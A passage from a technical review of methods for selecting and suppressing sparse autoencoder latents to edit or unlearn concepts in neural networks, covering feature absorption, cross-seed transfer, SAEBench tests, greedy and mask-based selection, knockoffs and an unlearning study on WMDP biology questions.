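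The rate is probably too low, as they acknowledge, because it leaves out tokens on which the main latent still fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed part. In the invented example it would be at most 10%. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, instead measure how much of the letter's direction comes from latents other than the main ones:

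absorption score = S from other latents / (S from other latents + S from main latents)

The average over the 1,000 tokens in the example is 22%. This may be too high, because the settings used count every active latent that points even slightly along the probe's direction, including those that do so by chance.

A less sparse dictionary reduces absorption but causes other errors. In the sparsest dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues found first-letter latents that seldom fired on the wrong tokens but missed many of the right ones. With more active latents per token, the first-letter latents missed fewer of the right tokens but fired on more of the wrong ones. Ablating them would therefore remove the concept more completely but cause more side effects. No dictionary had latents that classified first letters as well as linear probes did.

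### Missing and shared latents

A concept may also have no latent. This is expected for rare concepts, such as the London boroughs for which Templeton and colleagues could not find latents in their dictionaries. If two concepts add equally long vectors to the activations, but one occurs on one token in 1,000 and the other on one in 100,000, a latent for the first reduces the average reconstruction error about 100 times as much as a latent for the second. A dictionary with a limited number of latents will therefore tend to have a latent for the first and leave the second in the error term, or approximate it with latents for related things.

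The model may still represent such a concept clearly. With enough labelled examples, the editor can train a linear probe to find the concept's direction and then steer along it. But ranking the latents won't show that the concept is missing from them, because some latent always comes first. The editor will notice only when ablating even a long list of candidates has little effect.

Other latents represent several concepts, so ablating one to remove a single concept also removes others. Chanin and colleagues cite work by Bart Bussmann and colleagues, who trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Zeroing the Einstein latent to remove the concept "physicist" would also remove some of what the model represents about Einstein's nationality and the spelling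 of his name.

Danilov and colleagues describe a possible case in which a latent's mixture of concepts makes it hard to predict even which way an edit will move the model. Amplifying latent 220 at layer 17 makes the characters Gemma plays describe themselves in terms that hint at an AI. The edit moved the model's activations towards those of the role-played characters, although one would expect it to move them towards those of the default assistant. The latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.48 with that of a latent for narrative writing, and Danilov and colleagues suspect that latent 220 combines an AI identity with something related to role-play.

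### Moving an ablation to another dictionary

If latents were the model's own concepts, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Someone editing the model could then choose a latent in one autoencoder and ablate its counterpart in the other. Li (2026) tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. For each of three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size, Li trained five autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training data.

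To match two dictionaries, Li used the Hungarian method, an algorithm that pairs every latent in one with exactly one latent in the other so that the sum of the cosines between paired directions is as large as possible. Li then ablated each latent and its match separately and compared how they changed the network's output on images that neither autoencoder had seen in training. If Δ is the change from the first ablation and Δ′ the change from the second, the error is

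ε = Σ‖Δ′ − Δ‖² / Σ‖Δ‖²

where the sums run over the images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. For example, a matched ablation that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much just passes.

Li sampled 128 latents from each dictionary and matched each one with a latent in each of the other four dictionaries, which gave 2,560 pairs per combination. The last column of the table shows results for a weighted sum of all the latents in the second dictionary, fitted to approximate the first latent, in place of the single match.

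| Network and layer | Latents | Active per token | Pairs that pass | Weighted sums that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 304 (12%) | 345 (13%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,104 (43%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 1,852 (72%) |

These passes are not due to chance, because almost no pairs passed in the controls. When Li matched the latents into dictionaries whose directions stayed at their random starting values, none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any of the three combinations. With dictionaries trained on random vectors that had the same covariance as the real activations, one of 5,120 pairs passed (Li did not run this control for DINOv2's layer 6). Li also kept the trained dictionaries but shuffled the matches among the sampled latents. None of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, while 640 of the 1,536 unshuffled pairs for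 the same latents did.

A latent's effect often depends on which dictionary it comes from. Only 8% of the sampled latents in DINOv2's layer 6 passed with their matches in all four other dictionaries, compared with 57% in the most favourable combination. Even latents with similar directions can have different effects, because they can add the same vector to different parts of an image. At layer 6, 512 pairs had cosines above 0.7 for both their decoder directions and their encoder weights, but 208 of them failed. Comparing what the two latents add to the activations at the edited layer is a better check before ablating. With the same limit of 0.25, this comparison predicted the wrong outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs.

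If the second dictionary had merely split a latent into narrower ones, a weighted sum of these should reproduce the ablation, but this worked for very few of the failed pairs. The second dictionary's latents may instead be broader. For example, if the first dictionary has a latent for capital "L" and the second has only one for "L" in general, no weighted sum can isolate the capitals. The second dictionary may also lack the content altogether.

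These results may not carry over to language models. Li trained each autoencoder on about a million vectors, compared with 500 million tokens for those in SAEBench, and better-trained dictionaries might match each other more closely. Groups of latents may also transfer better than individual ones. Li cites a finding by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues that groups from different seeds can span the same space even when their individual latents differ. Anyone who switches to a new dictionary should still select the latents again, or at least test the matches.

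### Two tests for a small set of latents

Karvonen and colleagues devised two tests of whether a few latents contain a whole concept and little else. Both tests zero-ablate the latents and add the error term back, so the dictionary scores worse if part of the concept lies in the error term.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) automates the SHIFT experiment on biographies:

1. Train a classifier on biased data, for instance only male professors and female nurses.
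2. Train a second probe to predict the unwanted property, here gender, and rank the latents by their attribution to its output.
3. Zero-ablate the top k latents, and measure how well the biased classifier now recognises professions in balanced data.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended property − accuracy before)

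The experiments used four pairs of professions, with gender as the unwanted property, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with whether the review was positive as the unwanted property. By the same formula, Marks and colleagues' ablations in SHIFT would score 0.86 for Pythia-70M and 0.30 for Gemma-2 2B before any retraining.

A low SCR score can have two causes. The set may have missed some latents for gender, or it may have included some that the classifier needs for professions. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) separates the two. It uses five professions, or five product categories, and trains a probe for each. For every class, it ablates the k latents that contribute most to that class's probe and measures how much the accuracy of all five probes falls:

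TPP = average fall for the targeted class − average fall for the other classes

If ablating the latents for dentists lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other four probes' accuracy by 3 points on average, the difference is 17 points. A small fall for the dentist probe would mean that the set of latents is incomplete, and a large fall for the others would mean that the set isn't specific to dentists.

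Both tests take little compute because they need only stored activations and never run the rest of the model. But they measure what a probe can read from the edited activations, which may differ from what the model does with them. SCR also leaves the biased classifier unchanged, so gender information may survive in a form that this classifier doesn't use. SHIFT with retraining was stricter in this respect.

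Karvonen and colleagues ran both tests with sets of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents on seven kinds of autoencoder. They treat 20 as the standard size because a person can still inspect that many. On dictionaries with 65,000 latents for Gemma-2 2B, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both tests, at least with 40 to 200 active latents per token. The basic ReLU design did worst, and TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-anneal autoencoders were in between. Karvonen and colleagues report a 30 to 40% advantage for Matryoshka autoencoders, mainly on SCR and absorption. The order of the designs was much the same for sets of 5 to 50 latents but did not hold at 500.

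Surprisingly, TPP scores were highest for autoencoders with more than 400 active latents per token, well above the usual range, possibly because very sparse dictionaries have to combine several concepts in one latent. Scores were also higher for autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised Pythia-1B than for those trained on the real model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the probes on the random model were less accurate to begin with, so TPP scores are comparable only within one model.

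### Larger and nested dictionaries

A larger dictionary tends to make absorption worse, even though it has room for more concepts, reconstructs the activations better, and has latents with higher interpretability scores. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders, and SCR fell in most. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have up to a million latents, absorption, SCR and TPP all got worse with size, for both Gemma-2 2B and 9B.

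Part of the decline could be an artefact, because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues therefore compared dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents at every set size up to 500, and most designs still did worse at the larger size. The exceptions were Matryoshka autoencoders and the ReLU design, which improved from a very low level. The larger dictionaries may also have done worse because they were trained on no more data than the small ones.

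Matryoshka autoencoders address absorption more directly. They arrange the latents in nested groups, from a small group up to the full dictionary, and each group has to reconstruct the activations on its own. The loss includes the reconstruction errors of all the groups.

Suppose that the small group includes the latent for "starts with S", and that the "short" latent joins only in the full dictionary. On the word "short", the small group then leaves a squared error of 1 + δ², while the full dictionary leaves none. With the sparsity penalty from before, the loss on this word is

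1 + δ² + λ(2 − δ)

This is smallest at δ = λ/2, so if λ is 0.1, the "short" latent absorbs 5% of the S direction instead of all of it. The protection works only if the general latent belongs to a smaller group than the narrow latent does. The Matryoshka autoencoders in SAEBench limit the number of active latents and have no λ, so the 5% figure is only an illustration, but the mechanism is the same.

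In the benchmark, Matryoshka autoencoders were the only ones whose SCR scores generally rose as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. They showed no SCR advantage in the much smaller Pythia-160M, and on Gemma-2 2B they were often no better than other designs when more than 200 latents were active per token. They also reconstruct activations slightly less well than TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders, which leaves more in the error term. Another remedy is to train with labelled examples so that a single latent holds the concept, but this requires knowing in advance which concept to edit.

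## Automatic pruning of the candidate set

A ranking orders the latents but doesn't determine how many to keep. In SHIFT, people read 67 latents and judged each one. With thousands of candidates, a rule or an algorithm has to choose. It can also correct the ranking, because the latents with the best individual scores may not form the best set.

### Cut-offs

The simplest rule keeps the k latents with the highest scores. A larger k is not reliably better. When Liu and colleagues raised k from 100 to 1,500 for four ranking methods, steering success mostly rose quickly and then levelled off or fell, and no method improved over the whole range. A score threshold instead lets the number of latents vary, so a concept can keep two or twenty depending on how many are good.

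A threshold can also limit side effects. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, try to make language models forget individual authors from TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented writers. Let μᵢ(T) be latent i's average activation on texts about one author, multiplied by the length of its direction, and let μᵢ(B) be the same average on background texts. They keep every latent for which

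sᵢ = μᵢ(T) / (μᵢ(B) + ε) ≥ s_min

where ε is a tiny constant. Because the score is a ratio, a latent gains nothing by firing strongly on everything. If the edit subtracts α times each chosen latent's contribution, the average length of the change to a background activation vector is at most

(α / s_min) × (sum of μᵢ(T) over the chosen latents)

With α = 1 and five latents that each average 2 on the target, a threshold of 5 limits the average change to 2, and a threshold of 20 limits it to 0.5. Individual background tokens can still change a lot, and a small change in one direction may affect the output more than a large change in another. If no latent passes the threshold, Zehavi and colleagues keep the top-scoring one, so the bound no longer holds. This is most likely to happen when the dictionary has no latent for the author, which is also when an edit is most likely to damage something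 else.

### Two latents that matter only together

Both rules judge latents one at a time, which fails when latents can stand in for each other. Suppose that a model can answer questions about volcanoes from either latent A or latent B, and that latents C and D each contribute a little. Ablating them gives these results (all the numbers are invented):

| Ablated | Accuracy on volcano questions | Accuracy on other questions |
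|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% |
| A | 90% | 80% |
| B | 90% | 79% |
| C | 84% | 79% |
| D | 86% | 76% |
| C and D | 80% | 75% |
| A and B | 12% | 79% |
| A, B and C | 8% | 78% |
| All four | 6% | 74% |

A and B have the smallest individual effects, so a top-2 rule picks C and D. Ablating C and D leaves 80% of the volcano answers, whereas ablating A and B would have left 12% and done less damage elsewhere. Attribution would probably lead to the same mistake, because a small change in A hardly affects the output while B is intact.

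Greedy selection tests sets of latents instead of single latents. An editor first sets a limit on side effects, such as keeping accuracy on other questions at 77% or more. Greedy addition starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the latent that most lowers accuracy on volcano questions without breaking the limit. In this example, it first picks C. Adding A or B then doesn't lower volcano accuracy any further, and adding D breaks the limit, so the search stops with volcano accuracy at 84%.

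Greedy removal starts with all four latents and repeatedly removes the one whose removal least weakens the intended effect, until the side effects are within the limit. Removing A or B would bring volcano accuracy back to about 80%, while removing D raises it only from 6% to 8%. The search therefore removes D, which brings accuracy on the other questions to 78%. This is within the limit, so the search stops with A, B and C. Greedy removal finds the pair A and B because it tests A while B is already ablated.

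Greedy removal is slower than greedy addition. To get from 100 candidates to ten latents, removal tests 4,995 sets of latents and addition tests 955, and each test runs the model on both the target and retain datasets. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best set. For example, greedy removal could discard one of three latents that only work together while the set is still too large for the effect to show.

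### Learned masks

Differential binary masking replaces this step-by-step search with gradient descent over all the units at once. Each unit gets one trainable weight mᵢ, which controls a gate

gᵢ = σ(mᵢ / T)

where T is a temperature and σ, as in a linear probe, gives a value between 0 and 1. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, a benchmark for separating the attributes of an entity, train the weights with pairs of prompts. Take the base prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt "Tokyo is a large city":

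1. Run the model on both prompts and record the unit activations at the last token of each city's name.
2. In the run on the base prompt, replace each activation by a mixture, (1 − gᵢ) aᵢ(base) + gᵢ aᵢ(source). A closed gate keeps the Paris value and an open one inserts the Tokyo value.
3. Compute the loss, L = −log P("Asia") + λ (|m₁| + |m₂| + …), and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Repeat over many pairs while lowering T, then keep the units whose gates are almost fully open.

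The first term of the loss rewards the counterfactual answer, which is the one the model would give if the city were Tokyo. The second term penalises large weights. As Huang and colleagues write it, this penalty pulls mᵢ towards zero, where the gate is half open, whereas a penalty on gᵢ would push the gate shut. With their penalty, a unit can take part in the edit during training but be left out of the final selection.

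Lowering the temperature T pushes the gates towards 0 or 1. At T = 1, weights of 0.5 and −0.5 give gates of 0.62 and 0.38, and small changes to the weights still move both gates. At T = 0.1, the same weights give 0.993 and 0.007. Starting at the low temperature would fix most gates before training had compared the units.

To learn a set of latents to ablate, an editor can use zero instead of the source value and reward removal of the target behaviour. The soft start may help with pairs like A and B because, when every gate is partly open, the effect of opening A's gate further already reflects the partial ablation of B.

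The loss above does not penalise side effects. In the multi-task version, Huang and colleagues add a term for each of the other attributes. For example, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French" after the same swap. The average of these terms has the same weight as the counterfactual term. Like the limit in greedy selection, these terms discourage side effects, but a large enough gain on the target can outweigh some damage.

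### Masks and sparse autoencoders in RAVEL

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Its score averages two percentages: how often the edit changes the intended attribute to the source's value, and how often the other attributes keep theirs. Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B on entities and on prompt templates that they had not used for training:

| Method | New entities | New templates |
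|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE latents chosen by a linear classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Learned directions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task learned directions | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that changed nothing would score about 50, because it would preserve every other attribute and never change the intended one. The sparse autoencoder therefore did slightly worse than no edit, and the ordinary mask did barely better than no edit. The scores are also slightly inflated, because Huang and colleagues tried every layer and reported each method's best test result.

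The masks in the table select coordinates of the residual stream, not latents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the selection rule. The classifier selected latents by how informative they are about an attribute, while the mask selected coordinates by their effect on the answer. The autoencoders were also at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues trained each one on only 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, and because their edit passes through the decoder, which loses the error term. A fairer test of selection would apply both rules to the same dictionary.

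In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used SAEBench's masks over latents on Gemma-2-2B. The task was to change which country the model says a city is in without changing its answers about other attributes, such as the city's language and continent. Each dictionary had about 65,000 latents.

| Dictionary | Latents in the mask | Active in at least eight contexts |
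|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 12,900 | 7,715 |
| TopK | 2,828 | 1,167 |
| Matryoshka | 3,654 | 1,750 |

The mask is meant to find the smallest set of latents that is enough for the swap, but these sets contain between 4 and 20% of the dictionary, too many for a person to read. Between 40 and 59% of their latents were active in fewer than eight contexts, so many probably contribute little. A latent that fires on neither prompt does not affect the counterfactual loss, so only the sparsity penalty can close its gate. An editor could therefore discard latents that never fire on the target set before training the mask, and try greedy removal on what remains.

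### Knockoffs

Selection from a large dictionary also picks up latents whose scores are high by luck. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a statistical method called Model-X knockoffs, which limits the expected share of such false discoveries. The method gives every latent an artificial rival:

1. For each latent Xⱼ, generate a knockoff that correlates with the other latents as Xⱼ does, without looking at the outcome Y. Given the real latents, the knockoff contains no information about Y.
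2. Fit one model that predicts Y from all the latents and all the knockoffs.
3. Compute Wⱼ, the importance of the latent in this model minus the importance of its knockoff.
4. Keep the latents with Wⱼ ≥ τ.

For a useless latent, Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents at or below −t therefore estimates how many of those at or above t are there by luck. Barber and Candès, who introduced knockoffs in 2015, set τ to the smallest t for which

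(1 + number of latents with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of latents with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

If 40 latents reach t and three reach −t, the ratio is (1 + 3)/40, which just meets a limit of q = 10%. Because of the added 1, the method selects either at least ten latents or none at this limit, so it cannot select a single latent for an edit like the Golden Gate Bridge one.

The guarantee holds for correlated latents and for any relation between latents and outcome, but it requires knowing the distribution of the latents. Gaussian knockoffs assume a normal distribution with a given covariance. Sparse autoencoder latents are zero on most tokens, so their distribution is far from normal and the limit q holds only approximately.

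The method's definition of a false discovery matters more for editing. Knockoffs count a latent as a false discovery if it adds nothing to the prediction of Y once the other latents are known. Two latents that always fire together on volcanoes are therefore both false discoveries, since each is redundant given the other. If the dictionary has split a concept among near-duplicate latents, the method may discard several of them, even though removing the concept requires ablating them all. Knockoffs suit an editor who wants a reliable list of separate signals for steering, but they don't measure the effects of editing a latent, because they use only activations and outcomes.

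### Adding neighbours of the best latents

Liu and colleagues go the other way and add relatives of the top-ranked latents. They argue that when a dictionary splits a concept, some of the pieces get low scores even though they would steer well. Their method, neighbour-integrated feature selection (NIFS), works on top of any ranking:

1. Take a pool of latents from the top of the ranking, larger than the k to be selected.
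2. Go down the ranking. Put each latent into a core set, and add the β latents from the pool whose directions have the highest cosine similarity with its own.
3. Stop when the core latents and their neighbours together number k.
4. Multiply each neighbour's steering strength by its highest cosine with any core latent.

With k = 100 and β = 4, the final set has 20 core latents and 80 neighbours if no neighbour appears twice. This set is the same size as the plain top 100, but its core latents don't extend as far down the ranking.

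Liu and colleagues combined NIFS with four rankings on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B. The three tasks were changing sentiment, making text less toxic, and resolving conflicts between information in the prompt and what the model has learned. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points (1.4 on average), and fluency hardly changed. Over five random seeds, the rise was significant at the lenient 10% level in 17 comparisons. On Gemma-3-12B, results improved in 11 of 12 comparisons.

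A control on the toxicity task supports the choice of neighbours. When random latents from the pool took the neighbours' places, success fell 2 to 6 points below NIFS and also below the plain top k. Using ten times as many latents did not help either. (The plain rankings score about 1 to 6 points lower in this experiment than in the main results for the same model and task, so only comparisons within it are safe.)

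It is less clear that the neighbours are pieces of a split concept. Liu and colleagues list two neighbours for each of the five latents that ranked highest for toxicity. A latent for profanity was a plausible neighbour of one for strong frustration or anger, but their cosine similarity was only 0.20. The three highest cosines, from 0.44 to 0.54, were for neighbours of latents with no obvious link to toxicity, such as one for medical test results. Because NIFS also uses the cosine to set each neighbour's strength, it gives these neighbours the most weight. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the initial ranking.

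### Pruning the dictionary itself

An editor can also prune once for all concepts by removing poor latents from the dictionary. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, do this for CLIP, a network that turns images into vectors. They give each latent two scores:

- For interpretability, a tool called CLIP-Dissect compares the latent's activations over many images with a list of concept names. It assigns the closest name, and the score is the similarity.
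- For steerability, LLaVA, a language model that receives CLIP's vectors, has to say in one word what a blank white image shows, while the latent is clamped at a high value. The score is the similarity between the answer and the latent's assigned name.

The utility of a latent is the sum of the two. Kulkarni and colleagues keep the best 30,000 of 65,536 latents.

Only 18.8% of the latents scored above average on both interpretability and steerability. Of the latents with above-average interpretability, 49% also had above-average steerability, compared with 41% of the rest, so interpretability only weakly predicted steerability here too.

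Pruning cannot add a concept that the dictionary lacks. The dictionary had latents for 96% of the 1,197 names in one list of visual concepts, but for only 73% of a list of 4,729 concepts related to its own training images. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore add one unit for each concept on the user's list that has no latent. They train the new units to restore the reconstruction that pruning has damaged, to match a second CLIP model's predictions of which concepts an image contains, and to ensure that the concepts can be read again from the reconstructed vector. The user supplies only the concept names, because the second CLIP model labels the images.

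The reported gains average 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability over three systems. The steerability gain was 27.5% for LLaVA-1.5 but only 2.1% for UnCLIP, an image generator. The reported steerability gain for LLaVA-MORE is 14.0%, but its scores rise from 0.179 to 0.192 in one test and from 0.177 to 0.189 in the other, a gain of about 7% in each. Using 7% would lower the average steerability gain to about 12%.

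The scores for LLaVA-1.5 show where the gains come from. The steering test below sets every unit to zero except the one being tested.

| Units | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| All original latents | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Discarded latents | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Retained latents | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Retained latents and added units | 0.244 | 0.261 |

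Removing the lowest-scoring latents necessarily raises the average score, but it doesn't change how steerable the retained latents are. Someone who had already found the best latent for "museum" therefore gains nothing. The benefit goes to someone whose concept had no latent and who now gets a unit that steers better than the average original latent, though not as well as the average retained one.

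### Dictionaries trained from labels

An editor who knows the concepts before training can avoid most of the selection by training the dictionary to represent each concept with an assigned latent. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained autoencoder for Stable Diffusion and uses SAeUron's score to assign one latent to each of 70 objects and styles. It then trains the autoencoder further with an extra loss of −log σ(vᵢ) whenever a concept is present, where vᵢ is the input to the assigned latent's activation function. This loss falls as the latent fires more strongly on its concept.

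To remove an object, SAeUron had to try 30 sets of latents at seven strengths, or 210 combinations. SAEmnesia tries one latent at seven strengths, which is 97% fewer combinations, but this figure does not count the additional training it needs.

On UnlearnCanvas, SAEmnesia averaged 91.5% for removing objects while keeping everything else. Its lead over SAeUron depends on which run of SAeUron is used. Cassano and colleagues measured SAeUron at 82.3%, which gives SAEmnesia a lead of 9.2 points. The SAeUron figures in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) average 90.0%, which would reduce the lead to 1.5 points.

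The difference was clearer when Cassano and colleagues removed nine objects one after another. SAEmnesia removed 92.4% of the targets and SAeUron removed 64%. But accuracy on everything that should have stayed was only 60.9% for SAEmnesia and 48.4% for SAeUron, so using one latent per concept does not prevent side effects from building up.

The extra loss makes the assigned latent fire on its concept, but no term directly prevents other latents from also carrying the concept. Cassano and colleagues show that the assigned latent alone identifies an object nearly as well as all the latents together. This is evidence that the latent is sufficient for detection, but the removal results are better evidence that little of the concept remains elsewhere.

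Kim and colleagues keep several latents per concept and train the patterns of activation to differ. Their method, SAEParate, uses a contrastive loss. For two images of the same concept, with activation patterns u and u⁺ scaled to length 1, it is

−log [ exp(u · u⁺ / τ) / Σ exp(u · u′ / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the other images in the batch. The loss is small when u resembles u⁺ more than it resembles the patterns of other concepts. SAEParate still ranks the latents afterwards and takes the top few, but the sets for different objects no longer overlap. It averages 95.1% on objects.

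Its advantage is greatest when the target is a combination, such as dogs in cartoon style, and the model should still draw other dogs and other cartoons:

| Method | Combination removed | Style consistency | Object consistency | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% |
| SAEmnesia (adapted) | 81.0% | 59.6% | 11.2% | 54.6% |
| SAEParate | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 98.8% |

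For this test, Kim and colleagues trained SAEParate with labels for the combinations themselves, and with extra pressure to separate combinations that share a style or an object. The other two methods were not designed for combinations, so the table shows what suitable labels can achieve but is less informative about which method would do best with equal supervision.

Zehavi and colleagues apply the same idea to text. They argue that a reconstruction loss neglects narrow targets because it rewards a latent in proportion to the variance it explains. In one layer of a Qwen model, the three main background directions had about 329 times the energy of the three main directions that remained in the target activations after removing the background directions. Their autoencoder, SCALPEL, has one block of latents for what texts share and another for what distinguishes an author. The contrastive loss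 pulls together rewritten versions of texts about the same author and pushes them away from the background. Only latents in the second block are candidates for editing.

The five best latents per author had an average score sᵢ of 1.9 in an ordinary autoencoder, 4.0 in a contrastive one with a single block, and 24.5 in SCALPEL. The training rewards this kind of selectivity, so a rise was expected. More convincing evidence is that SCALPEL preserved more of the models' other abilities than the ordinary autoencoder at the same level of forgetting, and was competitive with two methods that change the weights. The tests covered one dataset and three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

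### What labels cost

Labels are easy to get for image generators because the prompt already names the object and the style. Cassano and colleagues used 80 prompts per object. Labels for text take more work. Zehavi and colleagues had a language model rewrite the material on each author with 16 templates, translated it into three languages and back, and checked that names, dates and titles were unchanged. Coarser labels are sometimes enough. Kim and colleagues removed golden retrievers using only the labels "forget" and "retain".

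Anyone with such labels can also learn a direction for the concept directly. In RAVEL, multi-task learned directions scored 60.1 and 65.6, while the multi-task mask scored 53.7 and 53.9 with the same kind of supervision. A labelled dictionary therefore needs other advantages to be worth using, such as serving many concepts at once or letting a person inspect what the edit removes.

The larger loss is that latents trained for named concepts can only confirm biases the editor already suspected, whereas SHIFT's candidate list could reveal ones nobody had thought of. If a new concept comes up later, the editor has to train again or use the highest-scoring existing latent, as with an unsupervised dictionary. The choice of names also affects how many latents must be edited. Cassano and colleagues trained with the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman", so they had to edit two latents to suppress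 nudity. Similar concepts already interfere with each other among the 70 they used, and they expect stable assignments to become difficult with 20,000 or more.

### Controls for a pruned set

A change in the output is weak evidence that the right latents were selected, because almost any large enough edit changes the output. The basic control is to edit the same number of random latents. These should also fire about as often on the test prompts as the selected latents, and both edits should move the activation vector about the same distance.

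Hoang and colleagues' study of in-context learning, where the model has to work out a rule from examples in the prompt, shows why a control set should be matched for activity. In one task, the model had to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a random sequence. Hoang and colleagues looked for latents that were active at the last token before the answer and found four or five per dictionary. Five latents drawn at random from 65,000 would probably all be inactive at that token, and SHIFT's random control had the same weakness. A matched control draws from latents that are equally active at that token but that the selection rule rejected. The selected set also has to beat all of 19 matched draws, not just one, to bring the probability of that result arising by chance down to 5%.

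An edit that replaces the activation vector with the decoder's output needs a second control. Hoang and colleagues compare each ablation with the unedited reconstruction, which removes the error term from the comparison. Zehavi and colleagues found that inserting the reconstruction damaged performance on the background texts even with no latents removed.

The set should also contain no unnecessary latents. Undoing the edits one latent at a time reveals which edits have no effect. But if editing either of two latents is enough, both will wrongly appear unnecessary in this test, so an editor should also undo edits in groups.

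Finally, the test prompts should differ from the selection prompts in more than wording. Hoang and colleagues ablated the same latent in many contexts and found that the resulting changes in the model's output rarely pointed in the same direction. For latents linked to facts about cities, the changes often stayed within a few directions. For latents linked to copying and rule-following, they were mostly scattered, plausibly because the right answer in those tasks changes with every prompt. A set of latents that passes on one kind of prompt may therefore have a different effect on another.

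## Zeroing, clamping and conditional edits

Whether a latent is a good choice depends on the edit and its strength. In an experiment that later work on unlearning with sparse autoencoders builds on, setting a latent to zero left the model's answer unchanged, but setting it to about −20 made the model almost certain of a wrong answer. Someone who had tried only zero would have discarded the latent.

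### Four ways to suppress a latent

Let μᵢ be the average activation of latent i over ordinary text, and let every decoder direction dᵢ have length 1. All four edits keep the error term.

| Edit | New activation | Change to the vector | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 0 | −fᵢdᵢ | Small, but much of the concept may survive in other latents |
| Mean-ablation | μᵢ | (μᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ | Small, with a trace of the concept added where the latent was silent |
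| Negative clamping | −c wherever fᵢ > 0 | −(c + fᵢ)dᵢ | Large wherever the latent fires, including on harmless text |
| Conditional clamping | −c only where a further test is passed | −(c + fᵢ)dᵢ there, none elsewhere | Large on text that the test flags by mistake |

Mean-ablation makes most sense for neurons, which are rarely at zero, so zero may be an unusual value for them. Sparse latents are usually at zero. If a latent fires on one token in 1,000, with an average activation of 5 when it fires, its overall mean is 0.005, so mean-ablation and zero-ablation are nearly the same edit. The two differ noticeably only for latents that fire on a large share of tokens.

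Negative clamping is a different kind of edit because it sets a latent to a negative value, which the activation function never produces. A strong negative clamp reverses the concept and also weakens everything else at that token. In the earlier invented example, the bridge latent has activation 3 and the activation vector is (2.0, 3.5, 2.0). Clamping the latent at −20 changes the vector to (−11.8, −14.9, 2.0) and increases its length from 4.5 to 19.1. Layers in models such as Gemma rescale the vector to a standard length before using it, so the third coordinate, which the edit did not touch, reaches them at less than a quarter of its former strength.

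### Hazardous biology in two Gemma models

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the chat versions of Gemma 2B and Gemma-2 2B. They measured this knowledge with the 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions in WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 for Gemma 2B. The model still chose the right option in every order for 39 of these when the question itself was missing, so not all of the 172 measure knowledge.

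The latents were chosen using the frequency rule described earlier, with a cut-off of about 1%. The target set contained texts related to bioweapons, and the retain set contained Wikipedia articles.

The first experiment was on a single latent in layer 9 of Gemma 2B, which fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. The test question asked why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The right answer, A, mentions selective pressure from human activities. With the latent clamped to 0, the model still gave A a probability above 0.99. This probability began to fall at clamped values between −10 and −15, and at −18 to −20 the model gave the wrong answer C a probability above 0.99. Answers to unrelated MMLU questions did not get worse until the value went below −30. Clamping other randomly chosen latents that were active on the same question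 either had no effect or changed the answer but caused large side effects.

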